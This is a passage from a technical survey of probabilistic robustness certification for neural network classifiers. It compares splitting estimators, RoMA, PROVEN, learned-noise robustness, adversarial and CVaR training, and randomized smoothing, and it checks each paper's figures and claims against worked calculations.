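Suppose the margin under noise is normally distributed, with mean 6.2 and standard deviation 1. If each stage keeps the 10 percent of the remaining disturbances with the smallest margins, the thresholds are about 4.92, 3.87, 3.11, 2.48, 1.94, 1.45, 1.00, 0.59 and 0.20. Of the disturbances with a margin of 0.20 or less, 28 percent have a margin of zero or less. The estimated probability of an error is therefore 0.1⁹ × 0.28 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

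With 10,000 independent samples at each stage, the standard error would be about 9 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling needs about 430 billion runs for the same accuracy, while splitting needs about 90 million if it moves every copy 1,000 times at each of the nine refills.

Webb and colleagues used these settings on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 rules. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per rule. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328 rules.

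When splitting finds a violation, running the network on that input confirms that it can fail. A result of zero does not prove that no failures exist. If there are none, the thresholds never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product drops below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment. The method estimates the failure probability but gives no sampling risk δ for that estimate.

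### Copies that stay too close together

The method's weak point is that the random moves may not spread the samples out enough. Each survivor has about ten copies at the start of a stage, and if these stay close together, the sample covers only a few small regions of the noise below the threshold. A region that leads to failures can then drop out of the sample early. Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy on handwritten digits with 250 moves per stage and high accuracy with 1,000. Colour photographs, which had four times as many inputs, needed more moves.

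*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) found that too few moves make the estimated failure probability too low, so a network looks more robust than it is. On one digit, the 2018 method needed at least 500 moves per stage to reach the reference value. On ResNet18, a photo classifier with about 11 million parameters, it gave a failure probability of zero even with large samples and many moves, although other methods found failures.

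The remedy is to use the gradient of the margin, which shows how to change the input to lower the margin fastest. A hard threshold provides no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth weight, exp(−β max(g, 0)). At β = 0 all disturbances count equally, and as β grows, only failures keep their weight. The algorithm raises β in stages, multiplies the average changes in weight, and moves the samples using the gradient. On the same digit, 10 moves per stage were enough, though each move requires several gradient computations. On a linear test problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate than the others for the same amount of computation. No true value was available for the real networks, so the reference value on digits came from a very long run of the gradient method itself.

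Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs. But they note that estimates of rare events tend to be too low in most runs, with a few very high ones raising the average. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 100 times the true value at most 1 percent of the time. With 99 percent confidence, the failure probability is therefore at least a hundredth of the estimate. A safety case needs an upper limit, however, which unbiasedness alone doesn't provide.

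### A splitting test with a stated risk

An earlier paper by the same group, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), does attach a risk to the result. Its method keeps a small set of N samples. At each step, it replaces the sample with the highest margin with a new one, drawn from the noise restricted to margins below that value. The run ends when all N samples are failures or when it reaches a limit of m steps. If it reaches the limit first, the method certifies the network.

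This works because, if the replacements are independent draws, the number of steps before the run reaches the failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the failure probability. With N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is 46, and a limit of m = 64 steps keeps the risk of a false certificate at 1 percent. If the algorithm makes 40 random moves to produce each replacement, it runs the network about 2,600 times. The zero-failure rule would need 46 billion runs for the same risk.

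A small sample makes the test hard to pass. With N = 2, a network needs a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ to have a 50% chance of being certified at η = 10⁻¹⁰. With N = 20, a failure probability of about 10⁻¹¹ is enough, but the step limit rises to 512.

The stated risk is exact only when the replacements are ideal. Tit and colleagues prove that the true risk approaches the stated risk as the number of moves per replacement goes to infinity, but their experiments use only 20 or 40 moves. With N = 2, every replacement starts as a copy of the one remaining sample, so the two may stay close together for the whole run.

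Their results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks suggest that this problem is real. A complete verifier reached a decision in 219 of 225 cases. The splitting test agreed with it in 210 but certified the other nine, which the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute this to their tolerance, η = 10⁻⁵⁰, not being low enough, which would mean that the failures were rarer still. But with five inputs, a box that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input region has sides 10⁻¹⁰ of the range, which is finer than the roughly one part in 10⁷ that single-precision arithmetic can resolve. It seems more likely that the samples never reached the failures. The decisions were the same in ten repeated runs, so a 1 percent risk of chance error can't explain the nine certificates.

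The test is still fast. On ResNet50, a larger photo classifier, it certified 81 of 100 images at η = 10⁻¹⁵ and a radius of 0.02, with about 1,500 runs of the network per image.

### RoMA reads the tail from a normal curve

RoMA takes far less machinery. Levy and Katz, who fault margin bounds for concentrating on the worst case, wanted a method that treats a network like a jet engine with a measurable failure rate. It works as follows:

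1. Draw random disturbances within the radius (1,000 in most of the experiments) and run the network on each.
2. Record the highest softmax score that any wrong class receives, where "wrong" means different from the original prediction.
3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether the scores fit a normal distribution and gives extra weight to the ends of the sample.
4. If they don't fit, apply the Box–Cox transform, which replaces each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln x if λ = 0, with λ chosen to make the result as normal as possible. Test again, and give up if the scores still don't fit.
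5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and use the normal curve to find the probability that a score exceeds the cut-off, which must be transformed in the same way.

In the paper's first example, 10,000 disturbances of one photograph gave scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off is 0.6, so its Z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71. Under a normal curve, 95.7 percent of scores fall below the cut-off, leaving a failure probability of 4.3 percent. The paper reports a Z-score of 1.741 and a robustness of 95.91 percent. Rounding of the mean and standard deviation could raise the Z-score only to 1.735, so the paper seems to contain a small error, though it makes little difference to the result.

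The robustness score depends heavily on the cut-off, because RoMA does not count wrong answers with a softmax score below 0.6. Softmax scores sum to one, so a wrong class that scores more than 0.5 has beaten the original class. By the same normal curve, this happens in 49 percent of draws. The network therefore keeps its prediction in at most 51 percent of draws, yet its robustness score is 96 percent.

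This example also didn't need a normal curve. About 430 of the 10,000 scores should be above 0.6, and counting them would give the failure probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. In the second example, after a transform with λ = 0.534, the Z-score is 3.71 and the failure probability is about 10⁻⁴. The expected number of failures in the sample is therefore about one, so the curve is only just starting to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting.

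Only 1,282 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transform. With the transform, RoMA produced a result for 82 percent of queries in an experiment that varied the radius, and for 90.48 percent in one with a fixed radius of 0.04. If the figure of 1,282 also applies to the fixed-radius experiment, the transform worked for about 89 percent of the images that needed it. The 952 images in that experiment that got no score were left out of the averages, which could bias them in either direction.

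Levy and Katz argue that plain sampling is infeasible because adversarial inputs are so sparse. But in their results, the average failure probability ranged from 0.61 percent for trucks to 2.89 percent for cats. Counting the failures in 1,000 draws for each of the 1,000 images in a category would have measured these averages well and given a result for every image.

### A normality test can't vouch for the far tail

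The Anderson–Darling test can't guarantee that RoMA's scores are sound, although Levy and Katz write that it does and that RoMA "provides rigorous robustness guarantees". Passing the test means that the sample shows no clear sign of departing from a normal distribution. A stricter pass mark, such as the one they use, catches smaller irregularities in the sample, but it can't detect something the sample doesn't contain.

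Suppose the highest wrong score is normal with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05, except that one disturbance in 100,000 hits a small region where the score jumps to 0.9. A sample of 1,000 disturbances has a 99 percent chance of missing this region. The sampled scores then look normal because they all come from the normal part of the distribution, and the cut-off of 0.6 lies six standard deviations above their mean. RoMA would report a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, but the true value is 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher. With 1,000 draws and no failures, the zero-failure rule gives 99 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below 0.46 percent.

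This kind of jump is quite plausible, since the concern about neural networks is that small regions of bad inputs lie among good ones. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, a regulatory proposal built on RoMA, acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. Splitting could miss it too if the margin does not decline nearby. But if the margin falls gradually toward the region, splitting can follow the decline and return an actual failure, whereas RoMA uses only its initial sample.

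Even if the scores were perfectly normal, the estimated failure probability would be quite uncertain, because the mean and standard deviation come from a sample and small errors in them cause large relative errors in the tail. For a Z-score of 6 estimated from 1,000 draws, the standard error is about √((1 + 6²/2)/1000) = 0.14. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.73 to 6.27, which corresponds to failure probabilities from 5 × 10⁻⁹ down to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Standard statistical methods can compute an upper limit on this probability, but RoMA reports only the point estimate.

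The normal curve can also overestimate the probability of failure. Softmax scores never exceed 1, and the highest possible score within the ball may be much lower, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. RoMA therefore gives a positive failure probability even to a network that can't fail within the radius. Without knowing more about the network, we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

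### The comparison with exact counts

The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares it with Exact Count, the counting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks with two or five inputs.

| Inputs | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
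| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

RoMA came within one percentage point every time. But these networks fail on at least a tenth of their inputs, and counting failures among 10,000 random draws would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of half a point or less. An error of one point is also ten million times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so agreement within one point can't validate an estimate that small.

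The comparison included five ACAS Xu networks, but Exact Count timed out on all of them. Levy and Perl still describe the agreement within 1 percent as if it covered these networks. Their estimates of the five failure rates, between 0.8 and 2.8 percent, have some indirect support, since each falls inside the interval that Marzari and colleagues had computed for the same network with at least 99 percent confidence. However, even the narrowest interval, from 1.67 to 4.10 percent, is more than two percentage points wide. The input-splitting algorithm of Boetius and colleagues could provide a more precise check, since its bounds on failure rates need no assumption about the tail.

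In the 2025 paper, Levy and colleagues also tested two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, replacing single characters to imitate typing errors. The scores failed the normality test even after the transform. RoMA's robustness estimates from 500 sentences were 94.44 and 93.94 percent, and checking every replacement in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61 and 93.84 percent. The estimates were accurate to within 0.2 points even though RoMA's main assumption was false, so good agreement at the level of whole percentages is no evidence that the tail is normal.

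### Averaging over a category

A RoMA score applies to one input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category, such as all pictures of ships. The tool takes 100 images from the category, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the averages ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes.

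The images must represent the category. For airplanes, Levy and colleagues chose pictures of a single model, the Airbus A320-200, so the high robustness score is weak evidence about other aircraft. The paper defines robustness as the chance that the score of the true class changes by less than a set amount. Its tool uses RoMA to compute this chance, although RoMA defines robustness differently.

gRoMA adds an error term from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of n independent scores in an interval of width R, the inequality limits the chance of an overestimate of t or more to exp(−2nt²/R²). Levy and colleagues set t to 5 percentage points. A robustness score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so R should be 1, and 100 images then give a bound of exp(−0.5), or 61 percent. Bringing it down to 1 percent would take 921 images.

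They get much smaller figures, at most 0.16 percent, by setting R to ten standard deviations of the observed scores, five on either side of the mean. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can cross, and scores can fall more than five sample standard deviations from the mean. For ships, the reported figure implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the assumed interval runs from roughly 86 to 113 percent. The upper end is impossible, and a ship could score below the lower end. In the original RoMA experiment, which used a different network, the ship scores had a mean of 98.39 percent and a standard deviation of 6.63 points. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, at least one ship must have scored 71 percent or less.

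Even with a valid R, the error term would limit only how far the average RoMA score of the sampled images may be from the average RoMA score of the category. If RoMA underestimates the tail for every image, averaging doesn't remove that error, and the error term doesn't account for it. The tolerance of 5 points is also about 50 times as large as the 0.09 percent failure rate reported for airplanes. Shrinking the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images under Hoeffding's inequality.

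## Do these bounds describe the worst case or the average case?

Levy and Katz claim in a single sentence that margin bounds may be inadequate for regulatory certification. They set aside three papers that bound the probability of the margin exceeding a given value because, they say, these focus on worst-case behavior, while RoMA deals with "the more realistic, average case". They give no further argument, so whether the claim holds depends on what the three papers do.

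### The three papers behind the charge

Weng and colleagues write that most earlier research "merely focuses on the worst-case setting" and that their approach, PROVEN, goes beyond it. They consider noise from rounding, preprocessing and the environment. Levy and Katz are concerned with the same kind of accidental disturbance, such as scratches on a camera lens and communication faults.

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020), an earlier version of their work on certification from samples, uses random draws and does not search for the most harmful disturbance. The lowest of its 25,026 sampled margins serves as a bound on a quantile rather than the worst case, and an attacker could push the margin much lower.

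The third, *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018), by Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, is only loosely related. It concerns models, such as variational autoencoders (which generate new data), that draw a random "latent" variable while producing an output. Weng and colleagues point out that the randomness comes from this variable, rather than from the disturbance of the input as in PROVEN. The 2018 paper does contain a worst case, because it requires a property to hold with high probability for every input to the model.

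Levy and Katz's charge is plainly wrong about one of the three papers and partly right about another, which doesn't study classifiers under noise. It also has some basis for PROVEN. In the later version of their paper, Anderson and Sojoudi describe PROVEN in almost the same words that Levy and Katz use for all three works, and add that its certificates are relatively loose because it relies on worst-case methods. Levy and Katz may have applied a complaint about one method's technique to the whole group.

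### Worst over what?

We can tell what a bound describes from the value it would reach with unlimited computing time. A worst-case verifier would reach the lowest margin in the ball, while PROVEN's bound, refined by splitting, would reach P[g(X) > a]. In the earlier two-input example, the guaranteed probability rose from 25 percent to the true 85.9 percent as the pieces got smaller. A worst-case verifier could establish only that the network is unsafe at that radius.

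RoMA estimates nearly the same probability that PROVEN bounds. PROVEN gives a lower bound on the probability that the margin over one rival class stays positive. If RoMA's cut-off for softmax scores were set to zero, its score would estimate the probability that the margins over all rival classes stay positive. Levy and Katz's contrast between worst case and average case therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods' goals.

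PROVEN's proof depends on the worst case because it requires a linear function that lies below the margin at every point of the ball, including points that the noise almost never reaches. If each of 784 pixels independently moves up or down by ρ with equal probability, the probability of hitting any one corner of the ball is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁻²³⁶. The linear function must still be valid at that corner, and making it valid there can lower it elsewhere in the ball, where nearly all the noise falls.

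Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments show how closely this ties PROVEN to the worst-case radius. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 tanh neurons, PROVEN's bound on the margin drops from 2.20 at the average certified worst-case radius of 0.0068 to −26.31 at 0.01. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, it drops from 10.90 at the worst-case radius of 0.0023 to −91.20 at 0.003, while the bound from samples drops only from 33.17 to 33.12. In a companion paper, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), Anderson and Sojoudi report certifying noise regions nearly 50 times as large as PROVEN can. They advise against "re-tooling the worst-case bounding techniques" for random noise.

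PROVEN's Hoeffding formula adds a second worst case, over noise distributions, because it covers every kind of independent, zero-mean noise within ±ρ. For the earlier linear classifier with 784 weights of +1 or −1, a margin of 10 and a radius of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability to 8 × 10⁻¹². This is reasonably close to the true probability for coin-toss noise, where each input shifts by +0.05 or −0.05 with equal chance, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. For noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the true probability is below 10⁻³³. The bound is therefore needlessly weak for someone who knows that the noise is evenly spread, but it still holds for someone who knows only the noise's limits and can't rule out coin-toss noise.

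The worst case over distributions can also be the quantity being measured. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct prediction across all noise distributions in a given set. The table lists this measure alongside the others.

| Method | What it bounds or estimates | Worst case over | Chance comes from |
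|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | lowest margin in the ball | every disturbance | nothing |
| PROVEN, Gaussian formula | probability that the margin exceeds a | every point in the ball | the stated noise |
| PROVEN, Hoeffding formula | the same | every point in the ball; every independent, zero-mean noise within ±ρ | the noise |
| Input and neuron splitting | the same | every point in each piece | the stated noise |
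| Anderson and Sojoudi | margin level reached with probability 1 − η | nothing, or a short list of noise distributions | the noise and the draw of samples |
| RoMA | probability of no high-scoring error | nothing | the noise and the draw of samples |
| *Verification of deep probabilistic models* | probability that an output has a required property | every input to the model | the latent variable |
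| Wang and colleagues | lowest probability of a correct prediction | every noise distribution in a set | the noise |

Except for the 2018 work on latent variables, each of these bounds applies only to the region around a single input, so none of them shows that a classifier is robust around every photograph a camera might take.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Most of the methods above need someone to state how the noise behaves, or at least to supply samples of it. Wang and colleagues object that engineers rarely know this, and that the uniform and Gaussian noise in most papers is merely illustrative. Their measure for an image x with true class y is

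the minimum, over all noise distributions ω in the allowed set, of P[the network predicts y for x + noise drawn from ω].

Strictly speaking it is an infimum, since the set may not contain a distribution that attains the lowest value.

If the set contains a single distribution, the measure is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution on the ball, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful disturbance. How close the measure comes to the worst case therefore depends on which distributions are in the set.

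PROVEN's Hoeffding formula covers many distributions but can still give more than a worst-case answer, because its conditions exclude the most harmful ones. These include noise that is always at the worst corner and noise that jumps between opposite corners, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

Two simpler rules allow for some uncertainty about the noise. If sampling shows that the failure probability is at most η under each distribution on a short list, it is also at most η under any mixture of them, because a mixture's failure probability is a weighted average of theirs. And if the real noise is never more than K times as likely as the assumed noise to land in any given region, the real failure probability is at most Kη. With K = 10, a certificate for 10⁻⁴ becomes one for 10⁻³. Both rules require some knowledge of the real noise, but they give valid limits.

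Wang and colleagues instead train a small network to find harmful noise. It outputs the weights, centres and spreads of a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussian distributions. They draw noise from this mixture at low resolution, enlarge it to the size of the image and squash its values so that no pixel changes by more than the radius. They keep the classifier fixed and adjust the mixture to reduce the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class on correctly classified training images. They then add noise from the trained mixture to the test images and count how often the prediction stays correct.

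The noise may be the same for all images, or it may depend on the image's class, the image itself, or both. The table below shows results for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with seven Gaussians. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient to find a harmful disturbance.

| Radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise, range over the four versions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
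| 4/255 | 99.71% | 95.57 to 98.67% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 86.51 to 95.01% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 64.88 to 84.17% | 0.05% |

At a radius of 8/255, the most harmful learned noise caused errors 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for uniform noise. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset at 16/255, the figures for learned noise were 8 to 42 percentage points lower than those for uniform noise. Strong attacks left almost no predictions correct.

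Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative and present it as an answer to how robust a model is "at least". It is conservative compared with an estimate based on uniform noise, but it is not a lower bound, because a search through a limited family of distributions can miss the most harmful one. The estimate is then too high.

The paper's own results show that its search can miss the minimum. Noise that may depend on both the image and its class can do anything that class-dependent noise can, so the minimum share of correct predictions under it cannot be higher. But at 16/255, the search found noise that left 76.27 percent of predictions correct when it could use both, and 64.88 percent when it could use only the class. The first figure is therefore at least 11 points too high, and it comes from the version used in the paper's main comparison of networks. These numbers contradict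 the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence "consistently leads to more conservative" values.

A poor search also distorts the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 looks like the most robust of the four classifiers on CIFAR-10, at 86.8 percent, but the search in that test used image features from ResNet-50 itself. When Wang and colleagues used features from ResNet-18 instead, the search found noise that brought ResNet-50 down to 80.1 percent. With ResNet-18 features for all four classifiers, ResNet-50's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.9, so nearly half of its apparent lead came from the poor search.

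### Training between the average and the worst

The gap between a network's average-case and worst-case robustness also depends on how the network is trained. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, on undisturbed images. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image, then lowers the loss on the result. Training on randomly disturbed images lowers the average loss under noise.

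Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust learning in 2022. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes its aim as balancing average-case and worst-case performance. The method lowers the average loss over the worst share η of random disturbances. This average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), equals the ordinary average loss at η = 1 and approaches the worst case as η approaches zero.

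CVaR is useful because it bounds the failure probability. If the average margin over the worst 10 percent of disturbances is positive, then fewer than 10 percent of disturbances can have a margin of zero or less. Otherwise, the worst 10 percent would all be failures, and their average margin could not be positive.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models, which cover ten network architectures and seven image datasets. The table shows some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Stays correct" is the average probability that an image classified correctly without noise keeps its correct label under uniform noise. A radius of 0.03 is about 8 grey levels, and 0.12 is about 31. The last two columns multiply this probability by the accuracy without noise, which gives the chance that a random test image is classified correctly both with and without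 noise.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under a strong attack | Stays correct, 0.03 | Stays correct, 0.12 | Right before and after, 0.03 | Right before and after, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
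| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 47.06% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, whereas training on random noise improves only probabilistic robustness. Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness by definition, which partly explains why adversarial training improves both. But about half the test images remain vulnerable to attack after adversarial training, and random noise seldom causes errors even on those. Adversarial training evidently shrinks the regions that cause errors around these images without removing them.

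Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it directly. But the last two columns show that at a radius of 0.03, the PGD-trained network classifies 83.5 percent of images correctly both before and after the noise is added, compared with 92.6 percent for the ordinary network. The gap arises because the PGD-trained network misclassifies many more images even without noise. Adversarial training would therefore make errors more common in a system that meets only mild noise. At a radius of 0.12, the PGD-trained network does better than the ordinary one.

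They also report that the robustness of adversarially trained networks carries over less well to new images. For PGD training at a radius of 0.03, they give a gap of 11.4 points between training and test images. The gap can't be measured from the 99.63 percent in the table, since the figure for training images would then exceed 100 percent. Images misclassified without noise were probably counted as failures, in which case much of the gap is an ordinary loss of accuracy.

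An average over images can hide the ones that are less robust than the rest. At a noise radius of 0.03, the ordinary network keeps its correct predictions 97.64 percent of the time on average, but for about 10 percent of the images it classified correctly without noise, more than 1 percent of noise draws cause an error. PGD training reduces the share of such images to 2 percent. A regulator who cares about each input would learn more from this share than from the average.

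Adversarial training also makes the choice of noise distribution less important. At a radius of 0.12, changing from uniform to Gaussian noise lowers the ordinary network's figure from 47.07 to 30.6 percent, but lowers the PGD-trained network's only from 94.85 to 91.54 percent. Even a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches only 70.46 percent when tested on that noise.

CVaR training did poorly in this comparison. On CIFAR-10 it was less robust to uniform noise than plain training on that noise, lost more accuracy and took 61 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3. It offered some resistance to the PGD attack but none to the stronger one in the table. Zhang and colleagues found that the original CVaR code included images misclassified without noise when it measured robustness. They excluded those images, so their figures are not directly comparable with those published in 2022.

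A newer method does improve probabilistic robustness but reduces worst-case robustness. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir generate training examples with a noisy gradient search and give the most extreme ones less weight. They report these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under PGD attack | Robust to noise, scale 0.1 | Robust to noise, scale 0.2 |
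|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The new method gains 3.6 points at the larger noise scale but only 0.3 at the smaller one, and it loses 13 points under attack. The gain at the larger scale weakens the suggestion that standard adversarial training makes methods aimed at random noise unnecessary.

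The theory behind the method is simpler than it looks. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that contains an entropy, a divergence between two distributions and a normalising constant. When one writes these terms out, they cancel, and what remains is Markov's inequality:

P[error] ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (smallest loss at which the network can err).

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax score. When the classifier errs, that score is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 14 percent. This bound describes the average case in every respect, but it is weak, and it can certify a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ only if the average loss is below about 0.00007.

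Lowering the average loss to improve the bound amounts to ordinary training on random noise. The practical version instead trains on examples from the gradient search, weighted almost equally. At the paper's suggested setting, a difference of 5 in the loss changes an example's weight by only half a percent. At the larger noise scale, the method without weights achieves most of the gain over PGD training in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. The gain seems to come mainly from training on less extreme examples than PGD finds, which would also explain why the network is easier to attack.

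## Can a bound under random noise protect against an attacker?

A low probability of failure under random noise does not protect the network itself, because an attacker can search for the rare perturbations that make it fail. But the same probability gives a worst-case guarantee for a different classifier that takes a vote among the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input.

### One failure in a billion can be close by

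Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear margin. The errors then fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and for independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, that part is a single Gaussian variable with the same σ. If the noise causes an error with probability η, the nearest error therefore lies at a Euclidean distance of

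d = −σΦ⁻¹(η),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For η = 10⁻⁹ this distance is 6σ.

A typical draw of noise is much longer than 6σ, because every pixel adds to its length. With 784 pixels, its length is about √784 σ = 28σ. Such noise causes one error in a billion draws, while an attacker needs a disturbance less than a quarter as long. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, typical noise has length 388σ, and the attacker still needs only 6σ. Making errors under noise a million times rarer, by lowering η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, only roughly doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 3.1σ to 6σ.

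Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with the PGD attack. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

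The formula can also greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 and a typical length of 31.4 to a picture of a panda led an ImageNet classifier to label it "miniature poodle" in 0.1 percent of draws. The half-space formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the classifier's label was "indri", a kind of lemur.

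In principle, errors could surround an image without affecting η. Suppose a network with 784 inputs misclassified every point within σ of an image, apart from a tiny region around the image itself. Gaussian noise would land among these errors with a probability below 10⁻⁹⁶⁶. If instead the errors were all the points outside a ball centered on the image, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would put the nearest error about 32σ away. The failure probability alone therefore doesn't determine how far away the nearest error is.

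If a classifier misclassifies a fraction η of an image's noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to this problem, implies that at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(η) of an error, whatever shape the errors form. With η = 10⁻⁹, someone who can alter a picture after the camera has added its noise can cause an error with a change of at most 6σ at least half the time.

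Tests under noise can still help expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The test isn't conclusive, though, because one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks without improving under noise.

### How a vote turns noise into a guarantee

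Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class the network predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Early guarantees for it came from differential privacy, a theory of how noise can hide the difference between two similar databases. Zhao explains that if noise hides the difference between two similar images, their average class scores must be nearly equal. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius around an input within which the class probabilities can guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

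Let A and B be the classes the network returns most often and second most often on noisy copies of the image x₀, and let p_A and p_B be their probabilities. If an attacker moves the image by v, the noisy copies also move by v. How far can this lower the probability of A?

That depends on which inputs the network assigns to A, so the proof looks for the worst arrangement consistent with p_A. The shift changes the probability density at a point x₀ + z by the factor

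exp(v·z/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z extends in the direction of v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, A loses the most when it occupies exactly the points where this factor is lowest. These points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x₀. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by ‖v‖, so the new probability of A is at least

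Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ). A stays ahead of B, and of every less likely class, as long as

‖v‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If all we know about p_B is that it can't exceed 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the half-space distance again, with η = 1 − p_A, but it is now a guarantee for the smoothed classifier. If noise causes an error once in a billion draws, the smoothed classifier can't change its answer anywhere within 6σ, even though the original network may have an error right beside the image. A small pocket of errors affects too few noisy copies to change the majority vote. In the panda example, if all errors together made up 0.1 percent of the noisy copies, the smoothed classifier would be safe up to a distance of 0.247, ten times the distance to the indri error.

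The guarantee therefore protects only a system that uses the vote, so an engineer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then installs the original network gets no protection. Marzari and colleagues group smoothing with PROVEN as the probabilistic methods closest to their own, but PROVEN bounds how often random noise defeats the original network, whereas smoothing rules out every small attack on the smoothed classifier.

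Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any longer disturbance, there is some base network with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network than these two probabilities.

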